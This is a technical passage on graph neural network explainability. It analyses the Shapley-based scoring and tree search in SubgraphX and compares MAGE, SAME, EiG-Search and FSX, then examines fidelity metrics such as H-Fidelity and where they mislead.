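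Merged values can therefore rank candidate groups, but we should not read them as shares of the prediction. Yuan and colleagues justify their score with the Shapley axioms, but those axioms apply within each game and do not guarantee a fair comparison between merged players from different games.

### Why larger groups score higher

If all interactions are positive, adding a node to a group never lowers any of these scores. On the path, node 1 scores 0.40, nodes 1 and 2 score 0.60 as a merged player, and the full path scores 0.90. The whole graph always gets the entire output because it is the only player left.

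A larger group can score lower if some nodes count against the prediction. For example, adding a node that lowers the output by 0.2 in every coalition also lowers the merged player's value by 0.2. The best subgraph can therefore leave out such nodes, but it will usually include nodes that support the prediction even weakly. Without a size limit, SubgraphX would often return most of the graph.

That limit largely determines what an explanation can look like. In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues accepted subgraphs of up to 14 atoms from molecules that averaged about 25, so an explanation could cover more than half of a molecule. The version of SubgraphX in DGL, a software library for GNNs, returns at most three nodes by default. That is enough for a nitro group but not for a benzene ring, even if the model relies on the ring.

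### How SubgraphX estimates the merged value

For a candidate subgraph $G_i$, the set of players $P$ consists of $G_i$, as a single player, and each node outside it. The subgraph's score is the usual Shapley-weighted sum of its marginal contributions $f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S)$ over all coalitions $S$ of the other players, where $f$ is the probability of the predicted class after zero-filling. For a five-atom subgraph of a 24-atom molecule, 19 other atoms remain, so the sum has 524,288 terms. Each term takes two model calls, so scoring one candidate takes over a million calls, and the search has to score many candidates.

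Yuan and colleagues use two approximations. The first keeps only the nodes within $L$ steps of the subgraph as players, where $L$ is the number of GNN layers (three in all their models). The second replaces the full sum by an average over $T = 100$ sampled coalitions:

$$\phi(G_i) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[f(S_t \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S_t)\bigr]$$

This takes 200 model calls per subgraph, however large the graph is.

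In the path, the merged pair of nodes 1 and 2 contributes 0.3 or 0.9 with equal probability, so an average over 100 samples has a standard error of 0.03. For nodes 2 and 3, which contribute 0 or 0.9 with equal probability, the standard error is 0.045. The true gap between the pairs is 0.15, so 100 samples are nearly always enough to rank them correctly.

Telling apart subgraphs that differ by one unimportant atom is harder. The search compares many such candidates and keeps the one with the highest estimate, which favours subgraphs whose samples happened to give too high a score. Both DGL and DIG (the library in which Yuan and colleagues released their code) store each nonzero estimate and reuse it for the rest of the search, so searching longer does not correct these errors. A simple precaution is to score the best few candidates again with fresh samples before choosing one.

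### Which coalitions to sample

The pseudocode for SubgraphX samples a coalition but does not specify the probabilities. The obvious method, including each neighbour with a probability of one half, makes all coalitions equally likely. The average then estimates the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight, instead of the Shapley value.

On the path, node 1 contributes 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 to the four coalitions it can join. Its Banzhaf value is the plain average of these, 0.375, while its Shapley value is 0.40. Nodes 2 and 3 each have a Banzhaf value of 0.225 and a Shapley value of 0.25. The three Banzhaf values add up to 0.825 instead of 0.9, so they do not satisfy the efficiency axiom.

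The difference can be much larger when an interaction involves many nodes outside the subgraph. With five outside nodes, the Shapley value gives a merged player 1/6 of the interaction, and the Banzhaf value gives it 1/32. Uniform sampling also rarely tests very small or very large coalitions. With 20 neighbours, about 99% of uniformly drawn coalitions have between 5 and 15 members, compared with 52% under the Shapley weights.

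The correct procedure is to put the subgraph and its neighbours in random order and use the neighbours that come before the subgraph as the coalition. DGL's code does this, so it estimates the Shapley value. DIG's default scoring function is named as a Monte Carlo version of L-Shapley, which suggests it estimates the same value, and it also uses 100 samples. Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* uses the same method to explain neural networks in general. It adds features in random order and lets users merge features, such as all the pixels in one segment of an image.

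DGL's separate version of SubgraphX for graphs with several types of node contains an error. The code compares two inputs and restores the subgraph's features in the wrong one, which reverses the sign of every contribution. The search then favours the subgraphs that support the prediction least.

### What the cutoff leaves out

Restricting the players to nearby nodes doesn't determine how to treat the distant ones. In the pseudocode, SubgraphX sets their features to zero in every sample, while DGL keeps their original features. These choices can give opposite results if the model has a nonlinear readout.

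Suppose a network with a maximum readout outputs 1 if a molecule contains either of two distant atoms, A or B, and 0 otherwise. The exact Shapley value of A is 1/2. Now suppose B is beyond the cutoff. If B's features are set to zero, A always raises the output from 0 to 1 and scores 1. If B keeps its features, the output is already 1 without A, so A scores 0.

DGL also uses a shorter cutoff, one step less than the number of layers. For a one-layer GNN, this leaves no neighbours as players, so the score is just the drop in output after zeroing the subgraph's features. This rule gives no credit to either of two redundant groups.

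If the readout is linear and the output is logits, a node far enough from the subgraph cannot interact with it, so the node's features do not affect the score. But a cutoff of $L$ steps is not always enough, because two nodes can interact through a node between them, as the oxygens of a nitro group do. The results of Muschalik and colleagues imply that the cutoff is guaranteed to be exact only at $2L$ steps, or six for a three-layer GNN. In a molecule of 24 atoms, six steps from a subgraph often cover most of the molecule, so a safe cutoff would save little computation.

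None of the models that Yuan and colleagues explained meets the linearity condition. Four of their five graph classifiers use maximum pooling, which is not linear. The fifth, for BA-2Motifs, uses average pooling, which is linear. But SubgraphX computes its scores from probabilities for all the models, and this also breaks the condition.

The cutoff may still do little harm in practice. On 50 BBBP molecules, Yuan and colleagues found that explanations were about as faithful with the cutoff as without it. But this is an average from one data set, and two methods with similar averages can still choose different subgraphs.

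In node classification, the cutoff is exact whenever the subgraph contains the target node, because every node that can affect the prediction is then within $L$ steps of the subgraph. When pruning splits a subgraph, DIG is written to keep the piece with the target, which helps meet this condition.

### The Myerson-Taylor index

MAGE, short for Myerson-Taylor Structure-Aware Graph Explainer, scores pairs of nodes first and uses those scores for every group. It measures how much more nodes $i$ and $j$ add to a coalition $T$ together than they add separately:

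$$\delta_{ij}(T) = v_G(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v_G(T \cup \{i\}) - v_G(T \cup \{j\}) + v_G(T)$$

Here $v_G$ is the game behind the Myerson value, in which a disconnected coalition is worth the sum of its connected pieces. The Myerson-Taylor index of the pair is a weighted average of these amounts over all coalitions of the other nodes:

$$B_{ij} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1} \delta_{ij}(T)$$

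A single node gets only the value it has alone, so $B_{ii} = v_G(i)$. The Shapley-Taylor index has the same formula, with the original $v$ in place of $v_G$. The definition also covers larger groups, but MAGE uses only single nodes and pairs.

For nodes 1 and 2 of the path, $T$ is either empty or $\{3\}$. The joint gain is 0.3 when $T$ is empty and 0.9 when $T = \{3\}$, since $v_G(13) = v_G(23) = 0$. This gives $B_{12} = \tfrac23\bigl(0.3 + \tfrac12 \times 0.9\bigr) = 0.50$.

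| Pair | Shapley-Taylor | Myerson-Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| nodes 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| nodes 1 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| nodes 2 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Both columns add up to 0.90. The Myerson-Taylor index gives less to nodes 1 and 3, which can cooperate only through node 2. Adding half the scores of each node's pairs to the node's own value gives the Myerson values, which are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.20, as before.

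Bui and colleagues prove that the index is the only one that satisfies five axioms. Two of them, linearity and component efficiency, carry over from the Shapley and Myerson values. Under the third, restricted null player, a node that adds only its own separate value whenever it joins others to form a connected group gets that value and has no interactions. Under coalitional fairness, if two models differ only in their output for one connected coalition, the scores of all equally large subsets of that coalition differ by the same amount between the models. Under interaction distribution, if an effect needs every member of a connected group of two or more nodes, pairs get all the credit and single nodes get none.

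The interaction-distribution axiom makes pair scores easy to misread. A joint effect of six ring carbons contributes 1/15 of its size to each of the 15 pairs, including carbons on opposite sides of the ring. So two nodes can have a high score even if they have no joint effect as a pair. Muschalik and colleagues computed Shapley-Taylor scores for the pyridine molecule that their GNN correctly classified as not benzene. The most negative scores belonged to pairs of unbonded carbons on opposite sides of the ring. These scores probably include parts of larger interactions, so they do not show that the model compares opposite carbons directly.

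Since exact computation requires the output of every connected coalition, MAGE estimates the scores from random orders of the nodes. For each pair in each order, it takes the nodes that come before both members as $T$ and computes $\delta_{ij}(T)$. The average over many orders converges to the index because this procedure draws each coalition with the correct probability. Bui and colleagues used 200 orders.

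### How well pair scores predict a group's effect

Bui and colleagues tested different group scores on 50 images with two classifiers, ResNet50 and ViT-B/16. They divided each image into 49 patches, treated the patches as nodes, and joined neighbouring patches with edges. They used each kind of score to predict the output for a group of patches alone and the drop in output after removing the group. The table gives the average errors, so lower is better.

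| Score | ResNet50, group alone | ResNet50, group removed | ViT-B/16, group alone | ViT-B/16, group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of Shapley values | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.065 |
| Sum of Myerson values | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
| Shapley-Taylor pairs | 0.060 | 0.110 | 0.062 | 0.105 |
| Myerson-Taylor pairs | 0.056 | 0.108 | 0.032 | 0.075 |

They conclude that pairwise scores approximate a group's effect better than sums of node values. This holds for the Myerson-Taylor index in three of the four columns, but the Shapley-Taylor index did worse than the node values in both ViT-B/16 columns. The advantage in predicting the output of a group alone makes sense, because a sum of node values includes part of the group's interactions with outside nodes, which cannot occur when the group is alone. The experiment did not include merged players, and a grid of image patches is much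 more regular than a molecule, so the results are only indirect evidence about SubgraphX and MAGE on graphs.

### Several motifs, positive and negative

MAGE can return several connected subgraphs, which Bui and colleagues call motifs. It splits the pair scores into a positive part $B^+$ and a negative part $B^-$, and scores a motif $S$ by

$$\text{GrAttr}(S) = \sum_{\substack{i,j \in S \\ i \le j}} \bigl[\tau B^+_{ij} + (1-\tau) B^-_{ij}\bigr]$$

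where the user chooses $\tau$ between 0 and 1. At $\tau = 1$ only positive scores count, at $\tau = 0$ only negative ones do, and at $\tau = 0.5$ both have equal weight. The sum includes the nodes' own values, for which $i = j$.

MAGE then looks for up to $m$ motifs that do not overlap, contain at most $M$ nodes in total, and maximize

$$\sum_{l=1}^{m} \bigl|\text{GrAttr}(S_l)\bigr|$$

The absolute value lets a motif count as important when it works against the prediction. It also means that MAGE can give positive and negative parts a higher total score as separate motifs than as one. Suppose the pair scores in one part of a graph add up to 0.6, those in another part add up to −0.4, and the two parts do not interact. At $\tau = 0.5$, they contribute $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$ as two motifs but only $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$ as one.

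MAGE can return several separate motifs, which suits a molecule with two nitro groups far apart. SubgraphX returns a single connected piece, so its explanation must either leave out one group or include the atoms in between. But MAGE's objective ignores interactions between motifs, so it does not show whether the model needs both groups or either one is enough.

The size limit is still necessary because at $\tau = 1$, the value Bui and colleagues used in their benchmark tests, negative scores have no effect, so adding a node to a motif can never lower the motif's score. The number of motifs, $m$, matters less because MAGE can leave motifs empty.

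To demonstrate negative motifs, Bui and colleagues trained a GIN to distinguish graphs with a house from graphs with a three-by-three grid. They then inserted a ring of five nodes into a graph with a grid, and the model still classified it correctly. At $\tau = 1$, MAGE highlighted only the grid. At $\tau = 0.5$, it also marked the ring as evidence against the prediction. This is plausible because the outline of a house is a ring of five nodes, so the ring could push the model towards the house class.

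## Searching for the subgraph: Monte Carlo tree search and its alternatives

Once groups of nodes have scores, an explainer still has to find the best group. Yuan and colleagues consider scoring every connected subgraph but reject this as intractable for large, complex graphs. The number of connected subgraphs depends heavily on a graph's shape. Nitrobenzene has only 101, and a chain of 24 atoms has 300. If 12 of the 24 atoms form a chain and each has one of the other 12 attached, the number rises to 16,368. A hub with 23 neighbours has more than eight million. Listing every connected subgraph is therefore realistic for some small molecules and short sentences, but not for graphs with many branches.

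### The tree in SubgraphX

SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a search tree and searches mostly along the promising branches. The root of the tree is the whole graph. Each child is its parent with one node and that node's edges removed. If the removal splits the subgraph, the child keeps only the largest piece. Each branch ends at a leaf, a subgraph with at most $N_{\min}$ nodes.

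Each iteration follows one path from the root to a leaf. At every step, it moves to the child $j$ with the highest $Q_j + U_j$, where

$$Q_j = \frac{W_j}{C_j}, \qquad U_j = \lambda\, R_j\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_k C_k}}{1 + C_j}$$

Here $C_j$ is the number of earlier iterations that moved from this parent to child $j$, and $W_j$ is the total score of the leaves they reached. $Q_j$ is therefore the average score of those leaves, and it starts at 0. $R_j$ is the child's own score as a merged player. The sum runs over all children of the same parent, so $U_j$ shrinks as visits to $j$ accumulate and grows as its siblings are visited. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this exploration bonus.

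When the search reaches a leaf, it adds the leaf's score to $W_j$ and 1 to $C_j$ for every child on the path. Yuan and colleagues run 20 iterations with $\lambda$ set to 5 or 10 and return the leaf with the highest score.

### Two iterations on a five-node graph

Suppose we attach two more nodes, 4 and 5, to node 3 of the three-node path, and neither affects the output. A subgraph's score depends only on which of nodes 1, 2 and 3 it contains. From before, nodes 1 and 2 score 0.60, nodes 2 and 3 score 0.45, node 3 alone scores 0.25, and all three score 0.90. Leaves have at most two nodes, $\lambda = 10$, and the search tries nodes with the fewest edges first, in numerical order. Ties go to the first child.

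| Node removed from the full graph | Nodes left | $R$ | $Q + U$, iteration 1 | $Q + U$, iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.50 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0.90 | 0 | 9.00 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.90 | 0 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 6.00 |

In the first iteration all five children tie, so the search removes node 1. The next two subgraphs also have no visited children, so it removes node 2 and then node 4. It ends at the leaf with nodes 3 and 5, which scores 0.25. Each child on the path now has $C = 1$ and $W = 0.25$.

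In the second iteration, removing node 4 and removing node 5 tie for the highest total, and the search removes node 4. It hasn't tried any of the removals below that point, so it then removes nodes 1 and 2 and arrives at the same leaf, nodes 3 and 5. It reaches the best pair, nodes 1 and 2, only in the fourth iteration.

### What the selection rule implies

On the first visit to any subgraph, the children's scores have no effect. The sum under the square root is 0, so every $U_j$ is 0 and the order of the list determines which child is chosen. This probably happens often. With 20 iterations and up to 12 children at the root, many of those children receive only one or two visits, and most subgraphs further down receive one at most. Adding 1 to the sum would send the first visit to the highest-scoring child. In the example, the search would then find nodes 1 and 2 in its first iteration.

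After the first visit, the children's own scores affect the search far more than the leaf scores do. $Q_j$ averages differences between probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1. With $\lambda = 10$, an unvisited child with a score of 0.5 has a $U_j$ of 5 as soon as a sibling has had one visit. The search therefore spreads its visits roughly in proportion to the children's own scores.

Negative scores turn the exploration bonus into a penalty, which is largest for unvisited children. Suppose every child of the root scores −0.4 and the first iteration visits one of them. That child's $U_j$ is then −2, while the others have −4, so the search returns to the same child every time. This can happen when explaining a class that the model rejects. The DIG implementation runs a search for every class, including rejected ones.

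The "Monte Carlo" in the name is also misleading, because SubgraphX has no simulation stage. *Unveiling Interesting Insights* (2025), which applies MCTS to knowledge discovery, describes four standard stages: selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation. Simulation estimates a new position's value by playing on from it under a simple default policy, often with random moves. SubgraphX instead applies the same selection rule all the way to a leaf and takes the leaf's score. Its only randomness is in the coalitions it samples to estimate scores, so with exact scores and a fixed tie-breaking order, every run would give the same result.

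SubgraphX's search has two acknowledged sources. One is the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which also uses no random playouts. Its selection rule has the same form as SubgraphX's, but with a neural network's prior probability for each move in place of $R_j$. The other is *Multi-Objective Molecule Generation using Interpretable Substructures* (Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2020), which searches for the parts of a molecule responsible for a chemical property and already included the child's own score in the exploration bonus.

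Yuan and colleagues note that other search algorithms could replace MCTS, but they do not test any. Some of their baselines keep the tree search and change only how it scores a subgraph. The other two, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, learn masks over the graph and do not search for subgraphs. Without a comparison to greedy pruning, which always moves to the highest-scoring child, we cannot tell how much the tree search contributes.

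### How the code differs from the paper

Different orders of removal often lead to the same subgraph. If five atoms can be removed from a molecule in any order, 120 paths lead to the same result. The paper's formulas define the counts for each pair of parent and pruning action, so each path has its own statistics. DIG and DGL instead keep one record per subgraph, which all its parents share.

Sharing records changes the second iteration of the example. After the search removes node 4, one possible next subgraph, nodes 3 and 5, already has a visit from the first iteration. The sum under the square root is therefore no longer 0, so the scores now affect the choice, and the search moves to nodes 1, 2 and 3. It ends at nodes 2 and 3, with a score of 0.45 instead of 0.25.

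*FluxDisco* (2026), which searches for equations that describe dynamical systems, takes this idea further with Monte Carlo graph search, where a new result can update all the ancestors of a node, whichever route the search took. The two GNN libraries update only the subgraphs along the route.

The paper, DIG and DGL also choose the final subgraph differently. The paper's pseudocode returns the best of the leaves reached at the end of each iteration, so 20 iterations give at most 20 candidates. According to the paper's text, users can also take subgraphs of a specific size from inside the tree. DIG returns the best subgraph within the size limit from all those scored, whether or not the search visited them. DGL considers only leaves, including unvisited ones.

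This matters because the search scores all the children of each subgraph it passes through. In the example, the subgraph of nodes 1 and 2 is a child of the root, so the search scores it at the first step. After two iterations, the pseudocode would return nodes 3 and 5, while either library would return nodes 1 and 2. With a limit of three nodes, DIG would return nodes 1, 2 and 3, which score 0.90. The libraries' approach seems clearly better, since it uses scores that the search has already computed.

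For node classification, DIG is meant to protect the target node from pruning, but the check fails if the target has index 0 in its receptive field, because Python treats 0 as false. The search can then remove the node whose prediction it is supposed to explain.

### Which nodes to remove first

A large graph has too many nodes to try removing each one at every step, so Yuan and colleagues consider only 12. Low2high picks the 12 nodes with the fewest edges, and High2low picks the 12 with the most. Low2high mostly removes outer nodes one at a time. High2low tends to break the graph apart, so it reaches small subgraphs in fewer steps but can miss the best one.

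Nitrobenzene shows how this happens. Two of its atoms have three bonds: the nitrogen, and the carbon that carries the nitro group. Removing either one first loses the group. Removing the nitrogen breaks the group up, while removing the carbon separates it from a chain of five carbons, which SubgraphX keeps because it is the larger piece. To isolate the group, the search can first remove the carbon on the opposite side of the ring. Removing the carbon next to the nitrogen then leaves two pairs of carbons and the three-atom nitro group, which is now the largest piece.

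With only nine atoms, both strategies allow all of these removals. In a 24-atom molecule, High2low at first excludes half the atoms from removal, and these may include the one whose removal would preserve a nitro group. Much of the damage comes from keeping the largest piece regardless of its score. Making every piece a separate child would avoid this but would require scoring more subgraphs.

Yuan and colleagues used Low2high for all their models except one, a node classifier for a synthetic graph of 700 nodes. In their comparison on BBBP molecules, High2low was faster but gave somewhat less faithful explanations. DIG uses Low2high by default, with 14 nodes instead of 12, but DGL uses High2low. With their default settings, the two libraries can therefore give different explanations for the same prediction even if the scores are exact.

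### Should an explanation be connected?

Yuan and colleagues consider only connected subgraphs because they find disconnected nodes hard to understand. *Multi-Objective Molecule Generation using Interpretable Substructures* does the same to limit the search space, and adds that the structures that make molecules toxic are mostly connected. Both points are reasonable for a single functional group. A chemist can recognize a nitro group at once but would learn little from an oxygen and two carbons scattered across the molecule.

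Requiring a connected subgraph works badly when the evidence is in two separate places. *EiG-Search* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of p-dinitrobenzene, a benzene ring with nitro groups at opposite ends. The smallest connected subgraph that contains both groups has 10 of the molecule's 12 non-hydrogen atoms. If either group is enough for the prediction, showing only one could be adequate, but a reader might wrongly conclude that removing it would change the output.

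Sentences have the same problem, since words that carry sentiment are often far apart. *SAME* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2023) discusses the review "a carefully structured scream of consciousness that is tortured and unsettling -- but unquestionably alive". It criticizes SubgraphX for leaving out "but", the word that turns the sentence from negative to positive. However, the GNN may not rely on "but" at all, even though a human reader does.

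Connected explanations are easier to read but can be less faithful. SAME builds explanations out of connected pieces, and Ye and colleagues found that single-node pieces could give the most faithful explanations on most benchmarks. They used larger pieces anyway because the scattered nodes were hard to interpret, and they chose the size by looking at pictures of the results. Giving up some faithfulness for readability seems more worthwhile for molecules than for text, where readers can easily follow a few highlighted words.

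### SAME: growing pieces and combining them

SAME stands for Structure-Aware Shapley-based Multipiece Explanation. It scores groups as merged players, like SubgraphX, but builds them up from single nodes in two phases:

1. A tree search starts from one node and adds a neighbour at each step, until the piece reaches a size limit. It repeats this 20 times, starting from unvisited nodes while any remain, and stores every piece it scores.
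2. A second tree search takes the seven best pieces and combines them, one piece at a time, up to the size limit for the whole explanation. It scores each combination as one merged player, even if its parts are not connected.

Both phases use the $Q + U$ rule. Growing reaches a small explanation in fewer steps than pruning. A five-atom explanation takes five steps to grow from nothing, but up to 19 to prune from a 24-atom molecule. On MUTAG, pieces can have at most two atoms, so SAME has to assemble even a single nitro group from at least two pieces.

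The second tree search seems unnecessary for seven pieces, because one could score all 127 possible combinations. A more serious weakness is that the pseudocode selects the seven by score without checking whether they overlap, so they could all be variations on the same nitro group.

SAME can also discard pieces that matter only together. Suppose a model's output for p-dinitrobenzene is nonzero only when both nitro groups are present, and SAME uses the same three-step cutoff as SubgraphX. When SAME scores one group, it sets the other's features to zero because that group is beyond the cutoff. The output is always 0, so each group scores 0 and may never reach the second phase. If either group alone is enough for a nonzero output, both get high scores and the method works as intended.

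Ye and colleagues also prove a limit on how far such a search can fall short of the best explanation, but the result gives little assurance about SAME itself. The proof assumes that similar subgraphs have similar scores near the best one, which is doubtful for a structure like a benzene ring, where adding the sixth carbon can double the merged score. The proof also applies to a search that rules out a branch once an upper bound on its score is too low, and the $Q + U$ rule does not work that way.

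### EiG-Search: ranking edges instead of searching a tree

EiG-Search, by Lu and colleagues, replaces the tree with a ranked list of edges. It sets the weight of each edge to 0 in turn and ranks the edges by how much the output for the predicted class falls. It then tests the top two edges as an explanation, then the top three, and so on, until only one edge is left out. The number of candidates grows linearly with the number of edges instead of exponentially.

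To choose among the candidates, EiG-Search subtracts inverse fidelity from fidelity. The output for the intact graph cancels out, which leaves

$$f(S) - f(G \setminus S)$$

where $f(S)$ is the output with only the explanation's edges and $f(G \setminus S)$ is the output with only the others. The best explanation is therefore one that supports the prediction by itself and leaves little support behind. This also sets the explanation's size separately for each graph, so p-dinitrobenzene can have a larger explanation than nitrobenzene.

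Selecting edges has two advantages over selecting nodes. Every edge includes both its end nodes, so no node can appear in isolation. An explanation can also include two edges of a triangle without the third. Lu and colleagues define the intuitiveness of an explanation as the share of its separate parts that contain at least one edge. Edge selection always gets a perfect score by that definition, so their proof that it produces more "intuitive" explanations isn't evidence of what readers find intuitive. Edges are a poor choice when a model relies on the features of one atom, such as a chlorine, and ignores its bonds.

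Lu and colleagues call the edge score a linear gradient because they divide the drop in output by the size of the change to the graph. In an unweighted graph, that size is the same for every edge, so edges are ranked by the effect of removing them one at a time. This ranking has the problem with redundancy described at the start.

A hypothetical task in the EiG-Search paper, detecting whether a molecule has at least one nitro group, shows this weakness. In p-dinitrobenzene, removing any single bond would not change a perfect model's output, so every edge would score 0 and their ranking would be arbitrary. The selection formula would correctly prefer both groups (a difference of 1) to one group (a difference of 0), but EiG-Search might never test a subgraph that contains both groups and few other edges. A real GNN's output would probably change slightly with each removal, and the explanation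 would then depend on those small changes.

### FSX: messages first, then a game

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FSX*, use the network's internal messages to narrow down the graph before they play a cooperative game on it. SubgraphX needs only a GNN's inputs and outputs, but FSX has to change the computation inside its layers. It has three steps:

1. Weaken one message, along one edge in one layer, and record how much the predicted class's logit changes in either direction. Repeat this for every message.
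2. Keep the 20% of messages with the largest effects. The edges they travel along, and the nodes at the ends of those edges, form the key subgraph.
3. Score the nodes of the key subgraph with a modified Shapley value, estimated from 100 random orders.

A MUTAG molecule has about 20 bonds, and each carries messages in both directions, so a three-layer GNN has about 120 messages, of which FSX would keep 24. Feng and colleagues describe the first step as a single forward pass, but their pseudocode runs the network again for every message. FSX weakens messages one at a time, so it can overlook redundant evidence, as EiG-Search does. The key subgraph can be disconnected, so it can include two distant nitro groups if the messages in both have large enough effects.

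The game in the third step favours coalitions that contain important edges. The value of a coalition $S$ is

$$\nu(S) = g(I(S)) \cdot f(S)$$

where $f(S)$ is the model's output for the coalition, $I(S)$ is the total effect of the selected messages on the edges inside it, and $g$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. FSX then uses $g$ a second time, to give more weight to a node's marginal contribution when the coalition it completes contains important edges.

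The resulting scores no longer divide the output. Suppose the key subgraph has two nodes joined by one edge, and the model outputs 1 for the pair and 0 for either node alone. Let $g$ be 0.25 without the edge and 0.75 with it. The pair is then worth 0.75, and each node contributes 0 when it arrives first and 0.75 when it arrives second. The weighted average is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0 + 0.75 \times 0.75}{0.25 + 0.75} = 0.5625$$

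for each node, so the two scores add up to 1.125. That matches neither the model's output of 1 nor the pair's value of 0.75. The scores can still rank nodes, but the efficiency axiom does not hold, and we cannot read a score as a node's share of the prediction.

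## What fidelity measures and where it misleads

SubgraphX, GStarX and the other explainers score nodes or groups on very different scales, so we cannot tell from the scores which method explains a GNN best. Most comparisons therefore use fidelity and related measures.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Let $f(G)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the whole graph $G$, let $g$ be the explanation, and let $G \setminus g$ be the graph without it. Zhang and colleagues use three measures, which they average over the test graphs:

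$$\text{Fidelity} = f(G) - f(G \setminus g)$$

$$\text{Inverse fidelity} = f(G) - f(g)$$

$$\text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{|g|}{|G|}$$

High fidelity means the explanation is necessary, because removing it lowers the model's confidence in its prediction. Low inverse fidelity means the explanation is sufficient, because the model stays about as confident when given only the explanation. Inverse fidelity is negative when the model is more confident about the explanation alone than about the whole graph.

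The two measures can disagree. On the three-node path, the output is 0.9 for the whole graph, 0.3 for the coalitions {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and 0 for any other coalition.

| Explanation | Fidelity | Inverse fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| node 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| node 2, or node 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| nodes 1 and 2, or nodes 1 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| nodes 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| all three nodes | 0.9 | 0 |

Removing any pair of nodes lowers the prediction by 0.9, so fidelity cannot rank the pairs. Inverse fidelity can, because the prediction falls by 0.9 when only nodes 2 and 3 are kept and by 0.6 when either of the other pairs is kept. For single nodes, only fidelity distinguishes node 1 from the others. Yuan and colleagues report fidelity and sparsity for SubgraphX but not inverse fidelity, so their results show how necessary its explanations are but not whether they are sufficient.

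Fidelity and sufficiency also differ for a molecule with two nitro groups. If either group is enough for the prediction, an explanation containing only one is sufficient but has a fidelity of 0. If the prediction requires both, the same explanation has a fidelity of 1 but is not sufficient.

Some benchmarks, including *GNNX-BENCH* (2023), count only changes in the predicted label. They count a fall in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 as a full change but ignore a fall from 0.99 to 0.51. On the path, with a threshold of 0.5, every explanation in the table would be necessary and only the whole graph would be sufficient.

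The names also vary, so a metric called "fidelity" in one paper may have no counterpart in another. Many papers write Fidelity+ for fidelity and Fidelity− for inverse fidelity. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses "fidelity" for how closely the prediction from the explanation matches the one from the whole graph, which is a measure of sufficiency. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022), Fidelity+ starts from an empty input and adds the highest-scoring features one by one.

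### The narrow scale of H-Fidelity

Zhang and colleagues combine the measures into one number, harmonic fidelity or H-Fidelity. They multiply fidelity by the sparsity $s$ and inverse fidelity by $1-s$, rescale both results to run from 0 to 1 (with higher being better), and take the harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{(1+a)(1-b)}{2+a-b}, \qquad a = s \cdot \text{Fidelity}, \quad b = (1-s) \cdot \text{Inverse fidelity}$$

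If neither removing the explanation nor keeping only the explanation changes the output, $a$ and $b$ are both 0 and $H = 0.5$. At a sparsity of 0.5, an explanation with a fidelity of 1 and an inverse fidelity of 0 scores only $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$, though one might expect a score close to 1.

| Explanation | Fidelity | Inverse fidelity | $H$ at sparsity 0.5 | $H$ at sparsity 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
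| necessary and sufficient | 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.649 |
| sufficient only | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| necessary only | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.582 |
| neither | 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.459 |

If keeping only the explanation raises the probability, $H$ can go a little higher, up to 0.625 at a sparsity of 0.5. At a sparsity of 0.85, a difference of 0.05 between two methods is about a quarter of the gap between the worst and best rows.

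The middle rows swap order at a sparsity of about 0.71. When the explanation contains half the graph, sufficiency counts for more than necessity. At 15% of the graph, fidelity has almost six times the weight of inverse fidelity, so necessity counts for more. Zhang and colleagues ran each method at eight sparsity levels from 0.5 to 0.85 and reported its best H-Fidelity. Two methods' best scores can therefore come from explanations of different sizes, which makes them in effect different measures.

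H-Fidelity also gives exactly 0.5 to both the whole graph and an empty explanation, because in each case one measure is zero and the other is multiplied by zero. On the three-node path, both score higher than every real explanation. Node 1 alone scores 0.49, nodes 1 and 2 together score 0.41, and nodes 2 and 3 together score 0.31.

*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the characterization score, which is the harmonic mean of fidelity and one minus inverse fidelity, with no weighting by sparsity. It ranges from 0 to 1, and an explanation scores 0 if removing it leaves the prediction unchanged. On the path, nodes 1 and 2 score 0.55 and nodes 2 and 3 score 0.18. But the whole graph scores 0.95, so the measure works only for comparing explanations of the same size.

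### Explanation size

Yuan and colleagues note that smaller explanations tend to have lower fidelity, so they compare methods at similar levels of sparsity. They cannot match sparsity exactly because methods that return connected subgraphs or select edges cannot always produce a given number of nodes.

Another way to control size is to fix the number of edges. *DistShap* (Akkas, Devarakonda and Azad, 2025), a version of GNNShap that runs on many GPUs, compares explainers by the fidelity of their top 20 edges. This treats the methods equally but not the nodes they explain, because 20 edges are 20% of a neighbourhood with 100 edges and 2% of one with 1,000.

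Even at a fixed size, fidelity does not penalize an explanation for including irrelevant edges. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa et al., 2025) gives the example of a one-layer GNN and a target node at the end of a long chain. Only the edge into the target can affect the prediction. An explanation with that edge alone has the same fidelity as one with every edge in the chain, because removing either leaves the target without messages.

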